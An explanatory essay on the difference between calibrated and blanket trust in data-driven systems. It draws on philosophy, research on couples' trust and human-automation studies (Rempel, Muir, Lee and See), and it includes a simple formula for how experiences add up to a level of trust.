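# Calibrated trust and blanket trust in data-driven technology

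## What is the difference between calibrated trust and blanket trust?

Calibrated trust matches how much its target deserves to be trusted for a particular purpose. Someone with calibrated trust in a weather service plans a picnic around tomorrow's forecast, relies less on the forecast for ten days ahead, and would use another service if the next-day forecasts kept being wrong. Blanket trust covers every purpose and does not change with the evidence. Blanket distrust also covers every purpose and ignores the evidence. The idea of calibration comes from research on people working with automatic machines. Researchers now apply it to data-driven systems, which use data about people to inform or make decisions, with or without AI. Examples include credit scores and programs that read medical scans.

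Suppose a hospital shares its patients' records with a company, which uses them to build a tool that detects cancer on scans. A regulator oversees both the records and the tool. If a pollster asks a patient whether she trusts "the project", she has no good answer, because the question covers the tool, the hospital, the company and the regulator. These may deserve very different amounts of trust, and each has more than one job.

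### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something for a given purpose, under uncertainty and with something to lose. A patient needs to trust a hospital with her records because they could leak and she would mind if they did. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make trust deserved, such as competence, honesty and regard for the interests of the people affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The patient's trust can therefore change while the hospital's trustworthiness stays the same, and vice versa. People can also trust someone who is untrustworthy, as a swindler's victims do.

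People also cannot directly see whether a system is trustworthy, so they form an impression, often from limited cues. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude that engineers can build a safe system but cannot control how much people trust it. For instance, making an AI system's workings easier to interpret has had mixed effects on people's trust.

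Reliance is the behaviour of using a system or following its output, and it often occurs without trust. A patient who lives near only one hospital may distrust its cancer tool but still let it read her scan because the alternative is no scan. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. People can also trust a system without relying on it. *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, points out that a radiologist may personally trust an AI tool but not use it until the hospital has formally validated it. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of trust or distrust.

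Public acceptance of a system means that people support or tolerate it. They may do so because they trust it, but also because they expect benefits or have no alternative. Safeguards can even raise acceptance while lowering the need for trust. *Trust and the Goldacre Review* (Graham, Milne and colleagues, 2022) argues this about "trusted research environments", secure computing platforms where approved researchers can analyse health records remotely but cannot take out any individual's data. A review for the UK health department had recommended these platforms as a way to earn public trust. Graham and colleagues compare them to a bank vault that opens only when several managers enter their codes. This makes customers' money safer without making the managers more honest, so customers have less need to care whether the managers are honest.

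By this argument, a patient could happily accept the cancer tool project because the company works inside a locked system, even while thinking poorly of the company. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that some trust is still needed, because the managers might collude and somebody has to judge which uses of the records serve the public. They also think the label "trusted" does harm, because people who hear it may assume that no commercial firm will get access, and may feel betrayed when one does.

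### A trusts B to do C

The philosopher Russell Hardin described trust as generally having three parts: A trusts B to do C. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a neighbour you would trust to water a plant while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Survey respondents' trust in AI also varies with its use. Everett and colleagues report a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted it more in healthcare than in human resource management.

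Blanket trust drops the third part, what B is trusted to do, and leaves only "A trusts B". Without it, there is no way to tell whether the trust is deserved, because competence is always competence at something. A company's success at finding tumours has no bearing on whether it will refuse to sell the records it holds. Formal definitions of calibration include the third part for this reason. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as calibrated when one user's trust in one system matches that system's actual trustworthiness in a particular scenario.

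Most philosophers take the three-part relation as basic, but some disagree. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any particular task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love and friendship, which nobody analyses as "Antony loves Cleopatra for her such-and-such". They may well be right about families and friends. But two-part trust in an institution that holds medical records is a lot to ask, because on Graham and colleagues' account it means giving the institution wide discretion over one's interests.

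Two-part trust becomes blanket trust only when it is also insensitive to evidence. A person can trust a friend in general, rather than for specific tasks, and still stop trusting them after a betrayal.

This insensitivity is hard to spot from a single case. A patient who trusts every hospital completely will be right about an excellent one. Philosophers would call her trust well-grounded, because the hospital deserves it, but not justified, because she reached the right level by chance, without evidence. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) equates calibrated trust with well-grounded trust and treats justification separately. Conversely, a patient who relies on a careful but mistaken inspection report has justified trust in a hospital that does not deserve it. Trust that matches a hospital's quality on one occasion is therefore calibrated only in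 a thin sense. If the hospital got worse, a patient with calibrated trust would trust it less, while one with blanket trust would trust it as much as before.

### When trust and trustworthiness do not match

Trust and trustworthiness can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) presents these in a matrix adapted from earlier work on automation.

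| | Target deserves much trust | Target deserves little trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Person trusts it a lot** | Calibrated trust | Overtrust |
| **Person trusts it little** | Undertrust | Calibrated low trust, or warranted distrust |

Both mismatches are common. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that deceivers attract trust and that honest people can fail to get it. In the hospital, a radiologist who overtrusts the tool might stop checking scans it has marked clear, although it misses a certain kind of tumour. Everett and colleagues list experiments in which people overtrusted AI when making risky financial decisions and when telling enemy combatants from civilians. A radiologist who undertrusts the tool might ignore it even though it outperforms her, and patients who undertrust a well-run project might withdraw their records from it. Undertrust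 can lead to deaths just as overtrust can, but those deaths are less visible.

Low trust in something that deserves little trust is a success, although it would be a failure for a campaign to "build trust". In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using a system that estimates a person's risk of various illnesses and holds every certificate an independent agency could award. They argue that customers may rightly distrust the system because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risks, even if it doesn't actually do so.

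If the insurer does treat people fairly, the customers' distrust is justified by what they know, but the insurer does not deserve it. Paaßen and colleagues also give other grounds for distrust that do not depend on the insurer's conduct, including the view that a machine should never make decisions with such high stakes. Either way, a certificate for the tool does not establish how its owner will use it.

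The table simplifies in two ways. Trust comes in degrees, and the right level is often somewhere in the middle. And low trust can mean either active distrust or no attitude at all, since a patient who has never heard of the company neither trusts nor distrusts it. *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati, 2023) describes distrust as an expectation of harm that makes people vigilant and has its own causes, and objects to treating it as merely the absence of trust.

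Overtrust is not always a mistake. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It seems a poor model for medical records, since the patient would be harmed if whoever held the records misused them.

### The tool, the hospital, the company and the regulator

With the third part of the relation restored, the pollster's question to the patient breaks up into at least four.

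| What she depends on | For what | Evidence that should move her trust |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Finding tumours on scans like hers | Its error rates on similar patients and similar scanners |
| The hospital | Sharing only the records it said it would share, and testing the tool before using it | Its past handling of records, and whether its doctors can overrule the tool |
| The company | Using the records for this tool and nothing else, and reporting faults | The contract, outside audits, its conduct in earlier projects |
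| The regulator | Finding breaches and acting on them | Its powers, its inspections, the penalties it has imposed |

A patient with calibrated trust would probably have a different level of trust in each row. She might trust the tool a good deal for the kinds of scan it handled well in trials, and hardly at all for a kind nobody has tested it on. She might trust the hospital with her records, the company much less, and the regulator to act on a scandal but not to find one. If the company turned out to have reused the records for advertising, her trust in it would collapse. Her trust in the hospital would drop somewhat because the hospital chose this partner, and so would her trust in the regulator if it had been warned. Her view of the tool's accuracy need not change, unless she relied on the company's word for the trial results.

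A patient with blanket trust reasons that the hospital is good, so the tool must work, the company must be decent and somebody must be checking. The advertising story doesn't change her mind about any of this. A patient with blanket distrust refuses to let the tool be used on her scan, even after an independent trial with good results, which she takes as proof that the company improperly influenced the researchers.

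Patients do carry trust over from one thing to another. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, men facing AI-assisted diagnosis drew on their earlier treatment by clinicians and hospitals; one cited his hernia, knee and shoulder operations. This isn't necessarily blanket trust. A successful knee operation is almost no evidence about an image-reading program, but it is some evidence that the hospital employs careful people, who are less likely to buy a bad program. The patient's trust would become blanket trust if learning about the program's errors could not weaken it.

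Researchers have studied these targets unevenly. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of public trust in health AI. Twenty-eight focused on trust in the algorithm and only three on trust in organisations, such as the companies that develop the AI. So most of the available findings concern the first row of the table.

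### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would reject that first row because they think people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares a burglar with a patient. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do it again. The patient, in pain, goes to the family doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Both depend on another person's behaviour and have good grounds to predict it, but only the patient trusts that person. On the most influential accounts of trust, this is because the burglar does not expect the homeowner to act out of goodwill or obligation towards him.

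Hatherley argues that an AI system can meet neither expectation, because it has no motives, and therefore no goodwill, and cannot bear an obligation. If it misses a tumour and the patient dies, people will look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. Ryan reaches the same conclusion by going through a list of conditions for trust. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, but it cannot betray anyone and does not act from care or commitment. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy helps the companies behind it shift responsibility for what it does.

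One reply is that talk of trusting a technology often refers to people. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for use during childbirth, accepts that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but reads "trustworthy technology" as an indirect reference to those who make and deploy it, who can answer for that trust. Ryan does not dispute this. In his example, eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud.

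It does, however, raise a problem for the argument that a trusted party must be able to feel goodwill. By that test, companies and regulators can't be trusted either, unless trusting a company means trusting its staff, and Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about whether it does. Commitment is a better test here. The philosopher Katherine Hawley holds that trusting people means relying on them to meet a commitment, and a company, unlike the cancer tool, can make a commitment, break it and be penalised for breaking it.

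Everett and colleagues reply from psychology that people treat AI as something they can trust, whatever philosophers decide. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". This does not refute Hatherley, since people can be confused, but anyone who measures public attitudes still has to account for an attitude that people call trust.

Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust preserves most of both positions. Predictive trust is dependence plus the belief that things will go as expected, and its failure brings disappointment. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party ought to do what we depend on it to do, so its failure can be a betrayal. From here on, trust in a tool means only predictive trust, calibrated to how well the tool performs. Trust in a hospital, a company or a regulator also includes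 the expectation that it will keep its commitments to the people who depend on it, so evidence about its motives and past conduct is relevant too. "Reliance" still means using or following a system, whatever the user thinks of it.

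## What did Rempel and colleagues say about trust, and who first spoke of calibrating it?

Two unrelated groups of researchers appear in writing on trust as "Rempel and colleagues". John Rempel, a Canadian psychologist, published a theory of trust between romantic partners in 1985 with John Holmes and Mark Zanna. Emily Rempel, Julie Barnett and Hannah Durrant wrote in 2018 about how the British government should involve the public in its use of data. The idea of calibrated trust grew out of research on people who operate machines, not from either group. In that field, Bonnie Muir wrote in 1987 about calibrating users' trust in computerised decision aids, though she took much of her account of trust from the 1985 paper on couples.

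### Trust between partners

Before 1985, psychologists had mostly treated trust as a trait that people bring to all their dealings with others. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, argued that a couple's trust is specific to their relationship. A woman who is suspicious of people in general may start out suspicious of a new boyfriend, but ten years later her trust in him will depend mainly on what has happened between them.

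They deliberately defined trust broadly, as an expectation whose strength depends on the "subjective probability" a person assigns to some set of future events, meaning how likely she thinks they are. The definition doesn't specify which events count, so it can accommodate the third part of Hardin's formula, what A trusts B to do. Forty years later, John Rempel (2025), in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, concludes that any questionnaire that measures people's confidence in an expected outcome measures trust.

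The theory divides trust between partners into three components. Predictability concerns specific behaviour. A husband who always phones when he is late is predictable, because he has been consistent enough for his wife to foresee what he will do. Dependability, which John Rempel now calls reliability, concerns the kind of person he is, for instance whether he is honest and caring. If his wife concludes from the phone calls and much else that he is considerate, she thinks him dependable. Faith is her confidence that he will go on caring for her in circumstances that the past cannot settle, such as a serious illness that neither of them has yet faced. Rempel and his colleagues thought that trust rests on predictability early in a relationship, then on dependability and finally on faith.

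Their evidence came from a questionnaire. According to PsyToolkit, a website that hosts psychological tests, the sample was 30 married, 5 cohabiting and 12 dating couples (94 people), who had been together for 9.1 years on average. Rempel and colleagues started with 26 statements about a partner and cut them to 17 using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The answers fell into three groups that fitted the theory. Of the three components, faith had the strongest connection with love and happiness.

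Ninety-four people is a small sample for sorting 26 statements into groups, and it provides less independent information than its size suggests because partners describing the same relationship tend to give similar answers. John Rempel now calls the study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants to give dependable results, and says readers should treat its findings as preliminary. He thinks the theory and the questionnaire have lasted better. The study also could not show that the components develop in a particular order, because it surveyed established couples once and had not followed them from the beginning.

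The definition makes it possible to ask whether people's trust is accurate, because a subjective probability can be compared with what happens. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of such days. But the questionnaire measures only how much people trust their partners, not how trustworthy the partners are. In the copy that York University provides, one statement is about feeling confident that a partner is telling the truth even when his excuses sound unlikely. Agreeing with it raises a person's trust score. Agreement may well be a sign of a secure marriage, but it could also mean that the respondent has failed to notice an affair, since an unlikely excuse is some evidence of lying. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how truthful the partner was.

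### Later studies of couples

Researchers with larger samples have found the same three components. *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, a 2011 dissertation, reports them in the answers of 605 people. A fourth component, benevolence, emerged when the author added another questionnaire.

The idea that trust grows over the course of a relationship has less support. *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships* (Campbell and Camanto, 2025) describes a comparison of 387 people whose relationships were less than six months old with 460 people who had been with their partners for more than five years. Both groups scored about equally high on trust, with the new couples slightly higher if anything, whereas the long-standing partners should have scored higher if trust builds up with experience. The components of trust were also related in much the same way in both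 groups, so there was no sign that trust had changed in structure rather than in level.

Campbell and Camanto acknowledge that they did not follow the same people over time. But couples with little trust are presumably more likely to break up, which should have raised the average level of trust among those who had lasted five years. This makes the result harder to reconcile with the theory.

Campbell and Camanto's explanation is that the questionnaire measures how comfortable people are with what they currently have at stake, but not how much they have at stake. Someone four months into a relationship, with little to lose, may give the same trust score of 6 out of 7 as someone with a shared mortgage and two children. Campbell and Camanto call the missing quantity the depth of trust, and have not yet settled on a way to measure it. Surveys about AI could have the same problem if a person reports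 equal trust in a program that recommends films and one that reads her medical scans.

Campbell and Camanto write that as partners come to depend on each other more, trust has to rise with the risk to be properly "calibrated". They are matching trust to vulnerability, whereas calibrated trust in a machine or an institution matches its trustworthiness. By their standard, a wife's trust could be perfectly calibrated while her husband deceives her, provided she feels comfortable with how much she has to lose.

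### Muir applies the theory to machines

Engineers became interested in trust because people who supervise automatic systems sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. Raising or lowering everyone's trust would not have solved both problems.

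In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. Muir developed this idea in papers published in 1987 and 1994, which combined two accounts of trust. She took predictability, dependability and faith from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. The sociologist Bernard Barber supplied other expectations, including that people will perform their roles with technical competence and that those with a duty to others will put the others' interests first. In Muir's model, an operator first notices whether a machine behaves consistently, then comes to see it as dependable, and eventually has faith that it will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen.

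The model was meant to help calibrate users' trust. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to Muir's 1987 paper, but the definitions came later. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between how much users rely on a system and how reliable it is. That year John Lee and Neville Moray defined it as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do.

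Bauhs and Cooke define calibration in terms of behaviour, while Lee and Moray define it in terms of an attitude, so the same result can meet one definition and not the other. Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped people judge how reliable the system was, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. It therefore improved calibration by Lee and Moray's definition but largely failed to do so by Bauhs and Cooke's own.

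Muir has the best claim to have first written about calibrating trust in machines, although the definitions in use date from seven years later. Lee and See adopted Lee and Moray's definition and also credited Muir. On their graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and undertrust, which they call distrust, below it. They also described how precisely trust should vary with a system's level of capability, and across its different functions and situations. Their account became the standard one, and Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) start from it in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies.

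Lee and See also matched the three components of trust between partners to three kinds of information about a machine, which Lee and Moray had named performance, process and purpose. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the cancer-detection tool.

| Trust in a partner | Trust in a machine | Trust in the cancer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability: he behaves consistently | Performance: what the machine does, and how reliably | How often it finds tumours on scans like the patient's |
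| Dependability: he is honest and caring | Process: how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the task | Whether it responds to the tissue or to some quirk of the scanner |
| Faith: he will care for her whatever happens | Purpose: what its designers meant it for | Whether they built it to screen healthy people or to examine people with symptoms |

The matches become looser towards the bottom. Faith in a partner goes beyond the evidence, but a machine's designers can state its purpose in the manual. The top row is not an exact match either. A tool that misses every small tumour is perfectly predictable, but nobody should trust it to find small tumours. Lee and See deal with this by counting ability as well as predictability under performance. This is sensible, but competence is not one of the 1985 components.

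### A test in a simulated plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, report two experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. They could leave the work to automatic controls or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Competence is one of the expectations in Barber's theory of roles, so these results fit his theory better than Rempel and colleagues' theory of trust in couples.

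Trust did not grow in the predicted order either. With a few exceptions, it changed very little with experience. Faith mattered early on, and dependability and predictability mattered later, the reverse of the order Muir had taken from the 1985 paper. A new operator has no record to go on, so she may assume that whoever built the plant knew what they were doing. As she gains experience, she can replace that assumption with evidence.

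The order isn't settled, however. Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's research on workers adapting to new computer technology. The workers' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on faith, much as the 1985 theory would predict. Perhaps the order depends on how people feel at the start, since some of these workers were wary of automation. Campbell and Camanto could not find the expected growth even among couples, which is a reason not to assume that trust in a machine passes through fixed stages.

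Muir and Moray still concluded that theories of trust between people capture some important aspects of trust in machines. The operators' use of automation correlated highly with their trust in it, and they did the work by hand when they distrusted it.

Other results bear directly on calibration. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This could be an overreaction or a reasonable response, because a harmless fault may be a sign of a harmful one to come. When operators came to distrust one function of a component, they also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component of the same plant or to other systems. This is narrower than blanket distrust, and it seems sensible, because two functions of one device may well share a defect that a separate device probably doesn't have.

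Operators who trusted the automation more also monitored it less. If the automation deserves their trust, they should monitor it less, since the point of automation is to free people for other work. But an operator who trusts it too much will miss the evidence that could have corrected her. The radiologist who no longer checks cleared scans, for instance, doesn't see the errors that would lower her trust.

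### Emily Rempel and government data

The British government uses data about its citizens and also regulates that use, so it largely polices itself. In *Public engagement with UK government data science*, Emily Rempel, Barnett and Durrant (2018) argue that this makes it more important to give the public a say. By data science they mean both the technical work of combining and applying data and the effects of that work on society and politics.

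There was little research on involving the public in government data science, so they looked at earlier attempts to involve people in decisions about other technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and hydrogen energy. They searched three databases, added works that Barnett recommended, and stopped when further articles produced no new themes. This gave them 49 articles and 12 themes, which they merged into five. Each of the five became a proposition for governments:

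1. There are many publics, with different interests and views, and a government should think about which of them a project affects.
2. Giving people information about a project does not guarantee that they will accept it.
3. A government should find out what people's trust depends on, and behave in a trustworthy way.
4. Public discussion should be critical and continuous, and one-off events are not enough.
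5. People should have a say in what data science is for, as well as in questions of privacy and consent.

The paper is a narrative review, which brings together important works without formally grading their quality. Its authors say a systematic review could strengthen the lessons. They illustrate their propositions with real projects, including care.data, an abandoned scheme to link English patients' medical records. They did not test whether a government that followed the propositions would do better, so these are best read as informed advice.

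Emily Rempel and colleagues begin their argument about trust with what critics call the deficit model. Officials used to assume that people opposed nuclear power or pesticides because they did not understand the science, so that explaining it would win them over. When this didn't work, organisers of public consultations tried to build trust instead. Rempel and colleagues side with critics who regard this as the same mistake, because it still treats the public as having a deficit, now of trust, that someone has to correct. A deliberate effort to manufacture trust can also look untrustworthy if people notice it.

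They therefore hold that public engagement should not aim for trust, although it can hardly succeed without any. In their view, governments and developers are responsible for earning trust through their behaviour and should let the public influence what they do, and openness alone is not enough. Publishing data and minutes makes it easier to hold an organisation to account, but only if people have the time and skill to use them and someone then acts differently as a result.

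The third proposition comes closest to the idea of calibration. They write that trust attaches to different events, histories and organisations, so one cannot simply ask how much people trust data science. They cite Walls and colleagues, who found that people view government agencies with "critical trust", which is neither blind belief nor total scepticism. In another study they cite, people who believed more strongly that the public can make a difference trusted genetic science more and government less. In a British consultation on linking official records, participants trusted the government's intentions more than those of companies, but worried that government departments would lose or sell personal data.

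But trust that depends on events is not necessarily calibrated. The researchers who ran that consultation thought that news about Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by intelligence agencies, had encouraged a belief that data can never be secure. If a patient hears about Snowden and decides that her hospital will leak her records, her trust has responded to an event that is weak evidence about the hospital. Emily Rempel and colleagues explain why trust varies, but they do not offer a standard for deciding whether it has varied by the right amount.

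The phrase "calibrated trust" does not occur in their paper or in John Rempel's retrospective, and there is no mention of calibration in the abstract or questionnaire of the 1985 paper. The appropriate sources to cite are Muir for the idea and Lee and See for the definition. The 1985 paper supports the claim that trust is confidence in an expectation and differs from one relationship to the next, and the 2018 paper supports the claim that organisations should concentrate on deserving trust. Both claims are compatible with the view that people should match their trust to the evidence, but neither implies it.

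### How far a theory about couples applies elsewhere

John Rempel thinks the core of his theory applies to almost anything. He defines trust as certainty about an expectation, so he thinks people can trust whatever they can have expectations about, such as institutions, self-driving cars and AI. The definition does apply that widely, but it is the least substantial part of his theory. It even covers trusting an enemy to harm you, which Rempel calls distrust. He reserves "low trust" for people who have no idea what to expect. Applied to a cancer tool, the definition amounts to predictive trust.

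Most of the rest of the theory is about motives. By 1989 Holmes and Rempel had narrowed their definition of trust to confidence that a partner will be caring and responsive. In 2004 Paul Miller and John Rempel studied how trust changed in couples over two years. The changes depended less on what a partner had done in a conflict than on whether the other person still credited the partner with good motives. Interpreting a partner's bad behaviour generously could sustain trust, and trust encouraged people to interpret it that way.

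A machine has no motives to interpret, so if the cancer tool misses a tumour, the radiologist should ask how often that happens and on which scans, rather than excuse the error as well-intentioned. But people respond to machines socially. Lee and See cite experiments in which forcefully worded software appealed to dominant people and tentatively worded software appealed to submissive people. Wischnewski and colleagues note that users often treat automated systems as though they were human, and so move from relying on them to trusting them. This is a good reason to study how people trust each other. However, tentative wording does not make a program more accurate, so trust that depends on it is likely to be miscalibrated. A theory about couples may therefore describe fairly well how people come to trust machines, but still be a poor guide to how they should.

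Faith shows the difference most clearly. In the 1985 theory, trust matures by going beyond the evidence, which can be reasonable in a marriage. Evidence can't prove that a husband will stay through an illness, and a wife who demanded proof every week might drive him away. Her faith may even make him more reliable. A radiologist's faith in the cancer tool doesn't change its error rate, so she gains nothing by trusting it more than its results justify.

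Institutions are a harder case than machines because motives matter again. A company may be able to keep records private and still prefer to sell them. Lee and See's definition matches trust to capability, which is reasonable for a machine but leaves out a company's honesty and commitment. The couples theory is useful here, because a patient has good reason to ask whether the company is dependable as well as predictable, and whose interests it will serve when something unforeseen happens.

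But she cannot find out the way a wife does. Partners observe each other every day, while most patients know a hospital through a few members of staff, and know the company that built its software only through the news, if at all. Lee and See report that even employees trust a supervisor and an organisation for different reasons. They judge the supervisor by ability, integrity and benevolence, and the organisation by whether it supports its staff and treats them fairly. People also trust strangers in certain roles, such as engineers, because of the training and regulation behind them, which have no equivalent in marriage.

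People also expect different things from a partner and a hospital. According to Rempel, people want a partner who will put their wellbeing first. A hospital that did this for one patient would be unfair to the others. A patient can reasonably expect the hospital to keep its promises and apply its rules to her as it does to everyone else, and its treatment of other patients is better evidence that it will do so than its kindness to her.

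## How do good and bad considerations add up to a level of trust?

A patient who looks into how a hospital has treated other people will usually find a mixed record. The hospital may have kept thousands of files private but once posted a test result to the wrong address. On the accumulation view of trust, she weighs the good considerations against the bad ones, and the balance is her level of trust, which rises and falls by degrees as she learns more. Her decision may still be a plain yes or no, such as whether to let the hospital share her records, but it depends on what she could gain or lose as well as on how much she trusts the hospital.

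### A formula for the balance

A simplified formula expresses the view:

trust = (a + p) / (a + b + p + w·n)

Here p is the number of good experiences and n is the number of bad ones. The values a and b represent prior belief, and act like imaginary good and bad experiences from before the person started counting. The weight w is the importance of a bad experience relative to a good one, so if w is 5, one failure counts as much as five successes. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

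A radiologist with no strong expectations of the cancer tool (a = b = 1) sees it read 18 scans correctly and 2 wrongly. If w = 1, her trust is 19/22, or 0.86, which is close to the tool's success rate. If w = 5, it is 19/30, or 0.63. A colleague who sees the same 20 scans but starts with a = 1000, b = 1 and w = 1 ends up at 0.997. This is blanket trust, because the evidence barely changes it. The tool would have to fail about 1,000 times in a row to bring the colleague's trust down to 0.5, compared with 16 times for the first radiologist with w = 1.

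A large a can be justified. If the colleague had already checked the tool on 1,000 scans and found no errors, two errors should hardly change her trust. That trust is blanket trust only if she has no such evidence.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) tests a model that includes this formula as a special case, using data from 39 people. The participants steered four simulated drones and searched the drones' pictures for threats, helped by an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the detector's record, the other participants' data, the person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most participants,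 the detector's failures weighed more than its successes.

Regular new ratings helped the model, whose error rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials. The model also did not fit some people. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low throughout. Four participants almost always reported very low trust, which looks like blanket distrust.

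The formula also shows where trust settles after long experience. The effect of the radiologist's prior belief eventually fades, even if it takes thousands of scans, but the effect of the weight on failures never does. If the tool is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.9 when w = 1 and at 0.64 when w = 5. As a prediction of how often the tool will be right, 0.64 is too low. A missed tumour does far more harm than a correct reading does good, which is a reason to demand a higher success rate before relying on the tool, but it doesn't make the tool less accurate.

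Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant. Suppose a tool reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, but only 70% correctly after the hospital buys a new scanner. After 100 scans on the new machine, a radiologist who keeps a simple running count (w = 1) still trusts the tool at 0.93, because the 1,000 earlier scans outweigh the new ones. She could give older scans less weight, but then her trust would also swing more when the tool's accuracy had not changed.

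Most patients have little experience of their own to count. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of people and robots, also counts second-hand experience. If a teammate trusts a robot more than you do, you gain some good experience of it, in proportion to both the difference between your levels of trust and how much you trust the teammate. If the teammate trusts it less, you gain bad experience. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, which is a strong assumption to make about news stories and company brochures. A patient who hears the same story from ten friends should also avoid counting it ten times.

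### Trust changes how people read the evidence

The formula assumes that people count experiences in the same way whatever they already think. Research on couples suggests that they don't.

In a 1989 chapter, John Holmes and John Rempel also described trust as a balance between feelings of security and doubt. They thought trust passes through "tipping points". When trust is high, there is almost no room for doubt. Once a partner's behaviour no longer feels certain, trust drops to a medium level at which doubts are hard to set aside. When trust is low, the person expects to feel doubt and is often suspicious.

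Rempel describes an experiment, reported with Holmes, in which 82 established couples discussed a difficult issue in their relationship. Beforehand, some people recalled a time when their partner had responded to their needs, others a time when their partner had let them down, and the rest only thought about the issue. Each partner then watched a recording of the discussion alone and rated the moments that had affected them emotionally. The researchers divided the couples into thirds by their trust scores.

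High-trust couples were the most positive overall, especially after recalling a disappointment. Rempel argues that they fit bad experiences into a broader, mostly favourable picture of the relationship. Medium-trust couples were about as negative as low-trust ones. After recalling a kindness, they rated their partner's behaviour more favourably than the control group did but their partner's motives less favourably, as though afraid to get their hopes up. Low-trust couples rated behaviour most negatively whatever they had recalled, although recalling a kindness improved their view of their partner's motives.

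The experiment spread 82 couples over three levels of trust and three recall exercises, so each combination had only about nine couples. It also can't establish tipping points, because dividing people into thirds produces three groups whether or not anything changes abruptly between them. The best evidence for tipping points is that only medium-trust couples became more suspicious of their partner's motives after remembering something good, rather than falling halfway between the other two groups.

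The high-trust couples' reaction matters most for calibration, because a disappointment should count against a partner, at least slightly, and recalling one seems to have counted in the partner's favor. People with high trust can therefore discount the evidence they need to calibrate it. This may do no harm if the partner is as caring as he seems, but the same generosity would protect a husband who was having an affair.

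If trust affects how people read the evidence, it can also reinforce itself. Suppose every incident in a marriage is ambiguous, and a wife's chance of reading it as good equals her current level of trust. Two women who start with a = b = 1 and have equally considerate husbands could then end up at almost any two levels of trust, depending on how they happened to read the first few incidents. Further experience would not bring those levels together. A radiologist is less prone to this problem if she learns from later tests which scans really showed tumours, since those results leave her little to interpret.

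Trust also affects what people say to each other. *Trust and Communicated Attributions in Close Relationships* (Rempel, Ross and Holmes, 2001) analysed 850 explanations that 35 of the couples gave for events during their discussions. High-trust couples emphasised the good side of their relationship. Medium-trust couples discussed the issues openly but dwelt on what was wrong. Low-trust couples made mild, specific remarks that limited conflict, although their private ratings were the harshest. Differences in relationship satisfaction did not account for the results.

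Rempel thinks the same may be true of employees and citizens, so that people who argue still have hope, while those who stay silent may trust least. He has no data on either group, but the suggestion is plausible. A hospital that receives few complaints about how it uses records should not assume that its patients trust it.

### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, use the term "marginal trust" for the way new information builds or destroys trust. They observe that researchers know much less about this than about why people trust doctors more than politicians.

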